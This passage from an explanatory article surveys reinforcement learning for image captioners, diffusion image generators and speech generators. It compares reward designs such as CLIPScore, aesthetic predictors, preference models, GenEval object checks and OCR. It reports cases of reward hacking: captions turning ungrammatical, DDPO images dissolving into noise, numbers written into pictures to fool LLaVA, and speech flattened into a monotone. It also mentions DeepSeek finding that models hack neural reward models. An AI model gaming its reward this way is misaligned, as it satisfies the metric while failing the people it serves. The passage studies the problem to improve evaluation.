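Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the imitation stage, and $\eta$ is 0.2. Hao and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation.

The table gives average scores on prompts from real users.

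| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Engineered by people | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewritten after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Most of the gain in beauty came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added a little more and recovered some of the lost relevance. It helped more on plain image captions, which were unlike the prompts in the imitation data. The final rewrites still had lower similarity than the users' own prompts. Under the formula, a gain of 0.79 in beauty outweighs a loss of 0.02 in similarity, which lowers the reward by about 0.4. Hao and colleagues considered a similarity of 0.26 relevant enough.

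Whether a user would prefer the picture from a rewritten prompt depends on what they wanted. For "The roof is wet from the rain", the trained model added "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", among other terms, which would disappoint someone who wanted a photograph. Long rewrites sometimes produced beautiful but misleading pictures, especially for short prompts, so Hao and colleagues varied the maximum length during training. Three annotators generally preferred pictures from the rewritten prompts to those from the original prompts and, by a smaller margin, to those from prompts engineered by people. The annotators judged which pictures were more pleasing, so their ratings support the beauty term but don't test its trade-off with relevance.

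### Captioning with CLIP as the reward

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) trained captioners on MS COCO with self-critical training, as before, but used CLIPScore as the reward in place of CIDEr-D. Human reference captions usually mention only the most prominent objects, so CIDEr gives a captioner little reward for mentioning anything else.

The captions became more detailed but stopped being grammatical. One began "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area" and ended "motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match pictures with texts, not to judge grammar, so extra words that fit the picture could raise the score even if they made no sense in the sentence.

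To repair this, Cho and colleagues made damaged captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They trained a small network on top of CLIP's text network to tell damaged captions from intact ones, and adjusted the text network at the same time. The new network's output $g(c)$ is the probability that caption $c$ is grammatical, and the reward became

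$$R(I,c)=2\,\text{CLIP-S}(I,c)+g(c).$$

For the airport photograph, the captioner now wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The retrieval column below shows how often a CLIP network ranked the right photograph first when given the caption.

| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
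| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Human captions scored 29.5 per cent on the same retrieval test, so the ungrammatical captions identified their photographs much better than human ones did. Retrieval is a reasonable test of how distinctive a caption is, but a poor held-out metric here because it also relies on CLIP. The problem showed up in the CIDEr score, which fell from 110.3 to 11.2, though CIDEr also falls when a caption correctly mentions something the references omit.

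Cho and colleagues then asked people to compare captions for 50 images. Overall, people preferred captions from the combined reward to those from the CIDEr reward by 51.0 per cent to 30.8, with the rest ties. The margin over imitation alone was smaller, at 49.0 to 41.8, and only 44.6 to 44.2 on how well captions described relations between objects. People did not rate the captions trained on CLIPScore alone. The grammar term dealt with faults similar to those in its artificial examples. SPIDEr had similarly added CIDEr to supply the fluency that SPICE did not measure.

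### Denoising as a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of a model's outputs. This was difficult to apply to the image generator itself, which at the time was usually a diffusion model, because that probability is too hard to compute for diffusion models. The model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps. Many paths through these steps can lead to the same picture, and the picture's probability depends on all of them.

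Black and colleagues avoided the problem with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action, much as a captioner chooses one word at a time. At step $t$ the policy receives the prompt $c$, the step number and the noisy picture $x_t$, and produces the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. The network predicts an average value for each number in that picture, and the sampler adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size, so the probability of a single step is easy to calculate.

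All steps before the last get no reward, and the finished picture $x_0$ gets $r(x_0,c)$. In the simpler of two versions, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Suppose the network predicted 0.4 for one number and the random variation made it 0.5. Training moves the prediction towards 0.5 if the finished picture scores above average for its prompt, and away from 0.5 if it scores below average. Every step gets the same credit, including steps that made the picture worse.

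Training with the aesthetic predictor as the reward and animal names as prompts turned a model that made naturalistic pictures into one that made artistic drawings. Another reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture, and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared the description with the prompt. Before training, the model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", but after training on many such prompts together it improved even on the hardest ones. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that drawings of animals doing human activities may have been more common in the original training data, or that cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise.

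### Large files and miscounted turtles

Two of DDPO's rewards led to exploits. The first gave higher scores to pictures with larger file sizes after JPEG compression. Black and colleagues chose file size because it is simple to compute and users can't request it in a prompt, since captions rarely mention it. JPEG saves space on smooth, regular areas, so the model learned to add sharp edges and fine noise. As training continued, the animals in the prompts disappeared and the pictures became pure noise.

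Noise scores close to the maximum on this reward because it has almost no regularities to compress. The formula has no term for the prompt or for recognisable content, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that optimisation will reduce such omitted qualities as far as possible. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing else in the objective favoured an image of an animal over noise.

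The second exploit is more worrying because the reward was a plausible attempt to measure relevance. Black and colleagues gave the model prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and again calculated the score from LLaVA's description. The model learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". It was rewarded despite showing the wrong number of turtles, because LLaVA's description relied on the misspelt label.

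Researchers call this a typographic attack. They already knew that people could mislead vision models with written labels, but here the attack emerged from training without anyone intending it. A person would notice the error at once, but the reward was based only on LLaVA's description and included no independent count of the turtles.

Black and colleagues dealt with both problems by looking at the pictures and choosing the last model saved before the pictures deteriorated. They doubted that a KL penalty would do much better, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggested that it might have much the same effect as stopping training early. Choosing by eye works when the failure is obvious, such as static or a misspelt label. It is less reliable for the drift towards cartoons, which was gradual and left the pictures looking good.

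### Rewards learned from choices between pictures

In 2023, three preference reward models, ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), offered an alternative to formulas such as Hao and colleagues'. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 pairs of expert judgements on pictures generated from real users' prompts. They describe ImageReward as better aligned with human judgement than CLIP or the aesthetic predictor.

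Wu and colleagues give the usual training loss for preference models. For a prompt $p$, a preferred picture $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\log\sigma\left(R(p,y_w)-R(p,y_l)\right).$$

If the preferred picture scores 2 points higher than the other, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the network ranks wrongly. Because the score depends on both the prompt and the picture, the network can learn from people's choices how much beauty makes up for a loss of relevance. Hao and colleagues set that rate by hand in their formula, at one aesthetic point for 0.05 of CLIP similarity.

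People disagree about pictures, which limits how accurate any preference model can be. If 70 per cent of people prefer picture A to picture B, a model that always picks A is right 70 per cent of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. The loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the gap between the scores still reflects how divided people were.

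Optimisation can erase that division from the model's outputs. Korbak and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the formula implies that the trained model produces A 70 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, the same split as among the raters, and 97 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. Without a penalty, it would never produce B, even though 30 per cent of raters prefer it.

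A preference model can also reward pictures that people would not choose. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and checked its pictures with the aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. They judged the overoptimisation mild, and the pictures were still good after 20,000 queries.

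### DRaFT and training on 1.5 million prompts

DDPO works with any reward that a computer can calculate. DRaFT, which Kevin Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires a reward with a gradient, such as the output of a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would change the finished picture's score, then adjusts them directly. Zhang and colleagues recount that when DRaFT's developers trained a model on the aesthetic score, the model collapsed into producing very similar, high-scoring pictures. The aesthetic predictor's form may have contributed, because it is a weighted sum, which rises in the same direction for every picture, whatever the prompt.

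Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward as the reward. They used 1.5 million prompts written by real users, whereas DDPO had used at most 398. Their method extends DDPO and continues training on ordinary captioned images to limit overoptimisation. Of the other methods, ReFL, like DRaFT, uses the reward's gradient to update the model. Reward-weighted training teaches the model to imitate pictures made by the starting model, giving more weight to those with high scores, while RAFT teaches it to imitate the best pictures from the latest model.

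| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17 | 5.78 | – |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.44 | 5.82 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.34 | 5.88 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth of the five. Its pictures, like DRaFT's, often had excessive detail and fine-grained noise. The aesthetic score was not a reliable held-out metric either, since RAFT came second on it but last in the human ranking. It also wasn't fully independent of the winning method, whose ordinary training images had been filtered with the same predictor.

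Zhang and colleagues suspect that methods with direct access to the reward's gradient find exploits more easily. The comparison is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the methods also differ in other ways. The human ratings are good evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning can help. Raters preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's about 80 per cent of the time, judging both image quality and match to the prompt.

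Training on ImageReward also made people in the pictures less varied in skin tone. A score for one picture at a time can't prevent this, since each portrait of a light-skinned judge may be perfectly good. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a reward for a whole batch. A classifier sorts 16 pictures from the same prompt into four skin-tone categories, and the reward is the negative of

$$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(\text{share}_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}.$$

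This imbalance is 0 when each category has four pictures and 0.87 when one category has all 16. They also trained a model on an object detector's confidence that every object in the prompt was present, and another on all three rewards together.

| Trained on | ImageReward | Object detection | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
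| Object detection | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Skin-tone variety | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Training on skin-tone variety alone lowered the other two scores, while joint training kept most of the gain in each score. Here a hand-written reward corrected a side effect of a learned one. But the batch formula counts only skin tones, so sixteen portraits with the same pose, lighting and expression would earn the full reward if the classifier put four in each skin-tone category.

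## 2025: rewards that count objects, read text and transcribe speech

By 2025, developers were training image and speech generators on checks they classed as verifiable rewards. For example, if a prompt asks for three apples, an object detector can count the apples in the picture. If it asks for a label that reads "Consult Doctor", text-recognition software can read the label. Like other fixed rules, these checks need little compute and are repeatable. When a picture fails, a check can also show why, such as a missing apple, whereas a preference model gives only a number.

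Experience with language models strengthened the case for rewards that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems with answers that could be checked this way. It avoided neural reward models for this work because it had found that a model could learn to hack them during large-scale training. A model has much less room to exploit a reward that compares its final answer with the correct one.

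The argument is weaker for pictures and speech. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem is nearly everything the person wanted, but a good picture of three apples needs more than the right number of apples. The check also depends on a neural network to recognise the apples before they can be counted. Such a reward can therefore leave out qualities people care about, as a hand-written formula does, and score an output wrongly, as a learned scorer does.

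### GRPO with four pictures

DeepSeek's researchers also developed GRPO, which many of these projects used. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how well an output will score. GRPO does without that network by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. As with the four captions of the dog, each output's advantage $A_i$ is its distance from the group's mean score, in standard deviations. GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

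$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\log p_\theta(x_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs in the group and $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability of output $x_i$. The adjusted model generates a new group, and the cycle repeats.

Many versions add a KL penalty and limit how much one update can change the model. The table shows an invented group of four pictures for the prompt "a photo of three apples". An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if the detector finds exactly three apples and 0 otherwise, while a partial-credit rule deducts a third of a point for each missing or extra apple.

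| Picture | Apples detected | All-or-nothing score | Advantage | Partial-credit score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three apples in a row | 3 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.15 |
| Two apples | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.23 |
| Six apples | 6 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Three apples piled in a bowl | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.23 |

The bowl picture is correct, but its apples overlap and the detector finds only two. Both rules give it the same advantage as the picture that really has two apples. If this happens often, the model will learn to lay apples out in rows.

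Partial credit helps with prompts that the model never gets right. Under the all-or-nothing rule, four failures give training nothing to reinforce, as happened with the near-zero BLEU scores for stories. Partial credit rewards the nearest miss most, though in this group it also makes the picture with two apples slightly more likely.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. If the four scores were 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last picture would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success among three failures. If the extra 0.01 is only an error in the scorer, training reinforces that error as strongly as it would a real success.

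### How GenEval scores a picture

The object-counting reward comes from GenEval, a benchmark that Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) designed to compare image generators. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" and cover six tasks: drawing one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects of different colours.

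A detector, Mask2Former, finds the objects and outlines them. It was trained on MS COCO photographs, and the prompts use only the 80 object types labelled there. An object normally counts if the detector's confidence is above 0.3. For counting tasks the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tended to report too many doubtful objects when a picture contained several of the same type. To judge position, GenEval compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. To judge colour, it crops the picture to the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose between descriptions that name different colours.

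GenEval scores a picture 1 if it passes every check for its prompt and 0 otherwise. It averages these scores within each task and then across the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on 1,200 pictures, 800 from two image generators and 400 from a web search using CLIP. GenEval matched human annotators' judgements on 83 per cent of the pictures, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent. CLIPScore, with its threshold tuned separately for each task, reached 80 per cent overall but trailed GenEval by 22 percentage points on counting. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91 per cent of the time.

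These results made GenEval a reasonable choice for measuring the generators of 2023, but its errors were systematic. The detector made mistakes on overlapping objects of the same type, and on clip art and other simple drawings. The colour check made mistakes on objects with holes, because the outline could include whatever was visible through the hole. A model trained on the score can raise it by avoiding such pictures, even when they match the prompt.

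### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO, a training method from 2025, applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with 2.5 billion parameters. One version was trained on the GenEval checks, with partial credit, and another on text accuracy. For text, optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the image, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the words in the prompt. If the reward were simply the share of correct characters, a label that read "Consolt Docter" instead of "Consult Doctor" would score 0.86, with 12 of 14 characters right, counting the space.

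DDPO calculated the probability of each denoising step from the random noise in it, but this generator normally uses no randomness after the starting noise. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little random noise at every step, so that GRPO can train the generator much as DDPO would (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *DiffusionNFT*). Flow-GRPO also divides by a single standard deviation for all prompts, so it magnifies trivial differences within a group less than textbook GRPO does.

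Zheng and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on one reward at a time and measured the results with several other scores. Their figures need careful interpretation because guidance, a standard way of making pictures follow the prompt more closely, strongly affects this model even without further training. At each step, a guided generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference.

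| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward | Human Preference Score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.58 | 0.204 | 5.13 |
| Starting model, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.279 | 5.36 |
| Trained on GenEval, no guidance | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.248 | 5.15 |
| Trained on text accuracy, with guidance for the other scores | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.257 | 5.18 |
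| Released GenEval model, with guidance | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 0.274 | 5.32 |
| Released text model, with guidance | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.280 | 5.32 |

Flow-GRPO started this run from the model without guidance, which had a text accuracy of 0.12. Training on GenEval brought the GenEval score to 0.97 and raised text accuracy to 0.30, even though the reward never checked any text. Every other score in the table rose too. Much of the improvement probably came from following prompts better in general, which guidance also achieves.

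Someone choosing a generator would compare the trained model with the guided starting model instead. In that comparison, the trained model is far better at GenEval prompts but only about half as accurate at writing text, and its pictures score lower on ImageReward, the Human Preference Score and the aesthetic predictor. Training on one check replaced some of what guidance provides, mostly in the area the check covered. These results show that the training generalised only to a limited extent, but they aren't evidence that it did damage.

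The developers' released GenEval model, which uses guidance, scores 0.66 on text accuracy, compared with 0.59 for the guided starting model. Its ImageReward score is also higher, and its other two scores are only slightly lower. By these measures, Flow-GRPO trained a model to near-perfect GenEval scores without noticeably harming its other abilities.

Training on text accuracy alone did clearer harm. Zheng and colleagues found that it impaired the other scores, so they switched guidance on when measuring them. Even with guidance, ImageReward fell to 0.31, from 0.85 for the guided starting model, and the other two quality scores also fell. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on text accuracy had trained without guidance. The released text model, which uses guidance, scores close to the guided starting model, so rewarding legible text doesn't always make pictures worse.

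### DiffusionNFT

Zheng and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their method, DiffusionNFT, which uses the same rewards but updates the network differently. It adds noise to finished pictures and trains the network to predict how to remove it, as in the generator's original training, without calculating the probability of each step. Unlike in the original training, the network learns to make pictures more like the good ones and less like the bad ones.

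The method first converts each picture's raw reward into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\left[\frac{r^{\text{raw}}-\text{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right].$$

The mean is the average over pictures for the same prompt, $Z$ sets the scale, and "clip" limits the fraction to between −1 and 1. With all-or-nothing scores for the four apple pictures and a $Z$ of 0.5, the successful picture gets $r=1$ and the other three get $r=0.25$.

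The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=r\,\lVert v_\theta^{+}-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^{-}-v\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the correct direction for recovering the picture from the noise. In the simplest setting, $v_\theta^{+}$ is the network's own prediction, and $v_\theta^{-}$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old network's prediction. For a good picture, the network's prediction has to fit. For a bad picture, the mirror image has to fit, which pushes the network's own prediction the opposite way. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second part of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that their captioner improved much more when training included captions that people had rated badly.

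DiffusionNFT reached a GenEval score of 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, without guidance. Its text accuracy after that run was 0.36, close to Flow-GRPO's 0.30. Two quite different algorithms improved in the same uneven way when trained on the same reward. This suggests that the pattern depends more on what the reward measures than on how the model is trained.

Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on GenEval, text accuracy and three learned scores: PickScore, CLIPScore and the Human Preference Score. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy. It also had the highest ImageReward and aesthetic scores in their main comparison (1.49 and 6.01), neither of which was part of the reward. These held-out scores are encouraging, but human ratings would be a stronger test because the scores are not very independent of the reward. ImageReward, like two of the training rewards, predicts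 people's choices between generated pictures.

### GenEval drifts away from human judgement

All these results assume that a higher GenEval score means more pictures that match their prompts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator produced a picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six had been trained to handle longer, more detailed prompts, so they also produced a second set from rewritten versions. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered a separate question about picture quality, which helped keep ugly but correct pictures from counting as mismatches.

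The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed, using the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

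GenEval scores were within about 3 points of human judgement for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People ranked Gemini first, but it came third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers on image generation often report gains of only 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, much less than the error for Gemini.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector and CLIP stayed the same while the pictures changed. In MS COCO, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it labelled a correct one generated by Bagel as a bench and found no dining table. The rule for position also causes errors. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

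Drift of this kind makes GenEval too strict. A strict check gives a model less opportunity to earn points for wrong pictures, but GRPO lowers the probability of any picture that scores below its group's average, so correct pictures that the detector misreads become rarer. The reward then favours objects that look the way they do in MS COCO photographs. The human study can't rule out that GenEval also accepts some wrong pictures, since it compares totals, and a larger number of wrongly rejected pictures could hide them.

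The drift also casts doubt on Flow-GRPO's score of 0.97. Even with rewritten prompts, the highest GenEval score among the eight generators was Qwen-Image's 87.2 per cent, although people accepted 94.8 per cent of the same pictures. The evaluator therefore rejects some pictures that people accept. Flow-GRPO's much smaller model has probably reached 97 per cent partly by learning to draw objects in ways that the detector recognises. That may be harmless if the pictures still look good, but part of the gain from 0.63 to 0.97 may not be visible to a person.

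A later audit found the same strictness in individual pictures. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks a generated picture against each requirement in the prompt, then edits the picture or makes a new one if something is wrong. GenEval failed 227 of the system's pictures. Mun and colleagues showed these to GPT-5.5, which judged that 190 (84 per cent) met the requirements. It accepted all 19 failures on the one-object and two-object tasks, 35 of 41 on counting, and 75 of 90 on assigning colours to two objects.

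This is weaker evidence than the human study because a model judged the pictures and may have accepted them too readily. Mun and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since their system scored 90.0 per cent on GenEval and two rival methods reached 96 per cent. They point out that 84 per cent is not GenEval's overall rate of wrongly rejecting pictures, because the audit covered only pictures that had already failed. Still, the audit suggests that evaluator errors caused most of their system's 10-point shortfall, so training a model to close that gap would mainly fit it to the detector.

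GenEval 2 replaces the old prompts with 800 harder ones. Each contains 3 to 10 requirements, called atoms, which can be objects, attributes, relations or counts; "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. On a subset of these prompts, people judged that the best generator got every atom right only 35.8 per cent of the time, so the benchmark can again measure progress.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to answer a question about each atom and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The score for the whole prompt is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If they are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.45, so one failed requirement lowers the score sharply. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA scored a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5 per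 cent of the time. A method that uses a single question about the whole prompt did so 92.4 per cent of the time with the same underlying model.

They expect Soft-TIFA to drift less, because simple questions about single objects should depend less on a picture's overall style, but they say that avoiding drift is far from guaranteed. They tested it as a way to measure generators. Training a generator on it would be a harder test, because training would push the generator towards pictures that the vision-language model misjudges.

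### Accurate speech in a monotone

Speech generators raise the same problem, and a listening test shows its effect on people directly. A program can check generated speech by transcribing it with a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the text the generator was supposed to read. The character error rate is the proportion of wrong, missing and extra characters. It measures whether speech is intelligible but does not measure prosody, the pitch, rhythm and phrasing that make speech sound natural.

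Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech generator for call centres. They took Llasa-1B, an open model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens, and trained it further on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. The resulting starting model had an error rate of 2.90 per cent.

They then applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. The reward had two parts. With $c$ for the character error rate and $\ell$ for the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is high when the tokens are improbable, these were

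$$U_c=1-\tanh(\tau_c c),\qquad U_\ell=e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell},$$

where $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ are constants that set the scale. Each part is close to 1 when the speech does well. The reward combined them in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}.$$

If $U_c$ is 0.9 and $U_\ell$ is 0.3, the reward is 0.50, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.66. The harmonic mean makes it hard for a good score on one part to make up for a poor score on the other.

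Neither part rewards lively speech, and the likelihood term may discourage it, because expressive speech is less predictable. The starting model already made few transcription errors, so the likelihood term may also have had more room to improve. Shin and colleagues didn't train on the error rate alone, so they can't separate the effects of the two terms.

To measure naturalness, Shin and colleagues used 50 utterances from real call-centre conversations. In each trial, a listener heard two anonymous recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow, or called it a tie. Twenty-seven listeners aged 20 to 60 cast 596 votes. The researchers converted the votes to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91 per cent.

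| System | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74% | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 |

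GRPO gave the lowest error rate of any system but also the lowest rating. A developer who watched only the error rate would have seen a steady improvement. The rating fell by 396 points, which means that listeners would be expected to prefer the starting model about 91 per cent of the time. It fell because the trained model's speech had become nearly monotone, with less measured variation in pitch.

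Shin and colleagues next added a term for how closely the voice matched the target speaker. Other speech projects in 2025 had combined accuracy and speaker similarity and reported fewer errors and more faithful voices. Here the similarity score improved, but the error rate rose to 42.63 per cent. The model often read the text and then kept generating audio, without producing the token that ends the recording. Rennie and colleagues' captioner had also exploited a reward that handled sentence endings badly, but it is less clear that this model was reward hacking. A recording with many extra characters should lose most of its reward under the formula, so unstable training may be a better explanation. Shin and colleagues say only that the model had partially "hacked" the objective, and the quotation marks are theirs.

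Listeners still rated this model 125 points above the accurate monotone one, which shows how unpleasant the monotone speech was. They were judging pitch and flow, not whether the words were right, so callers might not prefer this model.

The alternative was to train on people's choices directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a text $x$, a preferred recording $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

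$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The loss falls as the model $\pi_\theta$ favours the preferred recording more strongly than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. There is no separate reward model to exploit, and the comparison discourages the model from moving too far from the reference. Shin and colleagues ran three rounds, each time generating new recordings, collecting 200 human preferences and using the previous round's model as the reference.

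The models from all three rounds were rated much higher than the GRPO model, but only the second round's model beat the starting model. Shin and colleagues write that the rating "rises" to 1097 in the first round, though the starting model was rated 1150. They also describe the method as restoring prosody, but the first round began from the starting model, whose prosody was intact. The experiment therefore does not show that training on preferences can repair prosody after GRPO has flattened it. The error rate was higher than the starting model's in every round.

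They suggest that later rounds add less because the recordings in each pair become more alike. That could explain why progress stopped, but not why the rating fell by 126 points in the third round. Chance may explain some of the movement. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each was in about 132 comparisons, and a win rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The second round's 40-point rating lead over the starting model implies an expected win rate of 56 per cent, which is within that margin. The fall from 1150 to 754 under GRPO is far outside it.

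## 2025 and 2026: attempts to repair the rewards for image generators

Preference scores, object detectors and models that check a picture against its prompt miss different flaws, and may also miss some of the same ones. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on several kinds of reward and saw malformed objects under every one. This group and four others proposed repairs. Some aim to score pictures more accurately, and others limit how far the optimiser can raise a score that is still flawed.

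### Malformed objects under four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates pictures, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: the Human Preference Score (HPS), an object detector, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and HPS and the detector combined. They tracked several other scores during training.

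Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model lowered the aesthetic score, HPS and DeQA (a measure of picture quality). Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and prompt-matching scores. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three broader scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward.

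The pictures changed to suit each reward. With HPS, they had striking, oversaturated colours, while with the detector and the prompt-matching model, they were simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Under all four rewards, some pictures had bent tennis rackets or duplicated limbs, and one showed a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of pictures to check whether the scorers could detect such faults. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but one was intact and the other visibly flawed. A scorer got one point for rating the intact picture higher and half a point for a tie.

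| Scorer | Preferred intact | Tie | Preferred flawed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS and the detector had similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS always scored one picture higher, but its choices were little better than chance. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, and it ranked 46 of the other 59 pairs correctly. A tie doesn't push a generator towards either picture in training, whereas the aesthetic predictor would push it slightly towards the flawed ones.

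### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is Hong and colleagues' own repair, a model judge with one narrow task. They show a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and ask whether it contains unrealistic faults. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

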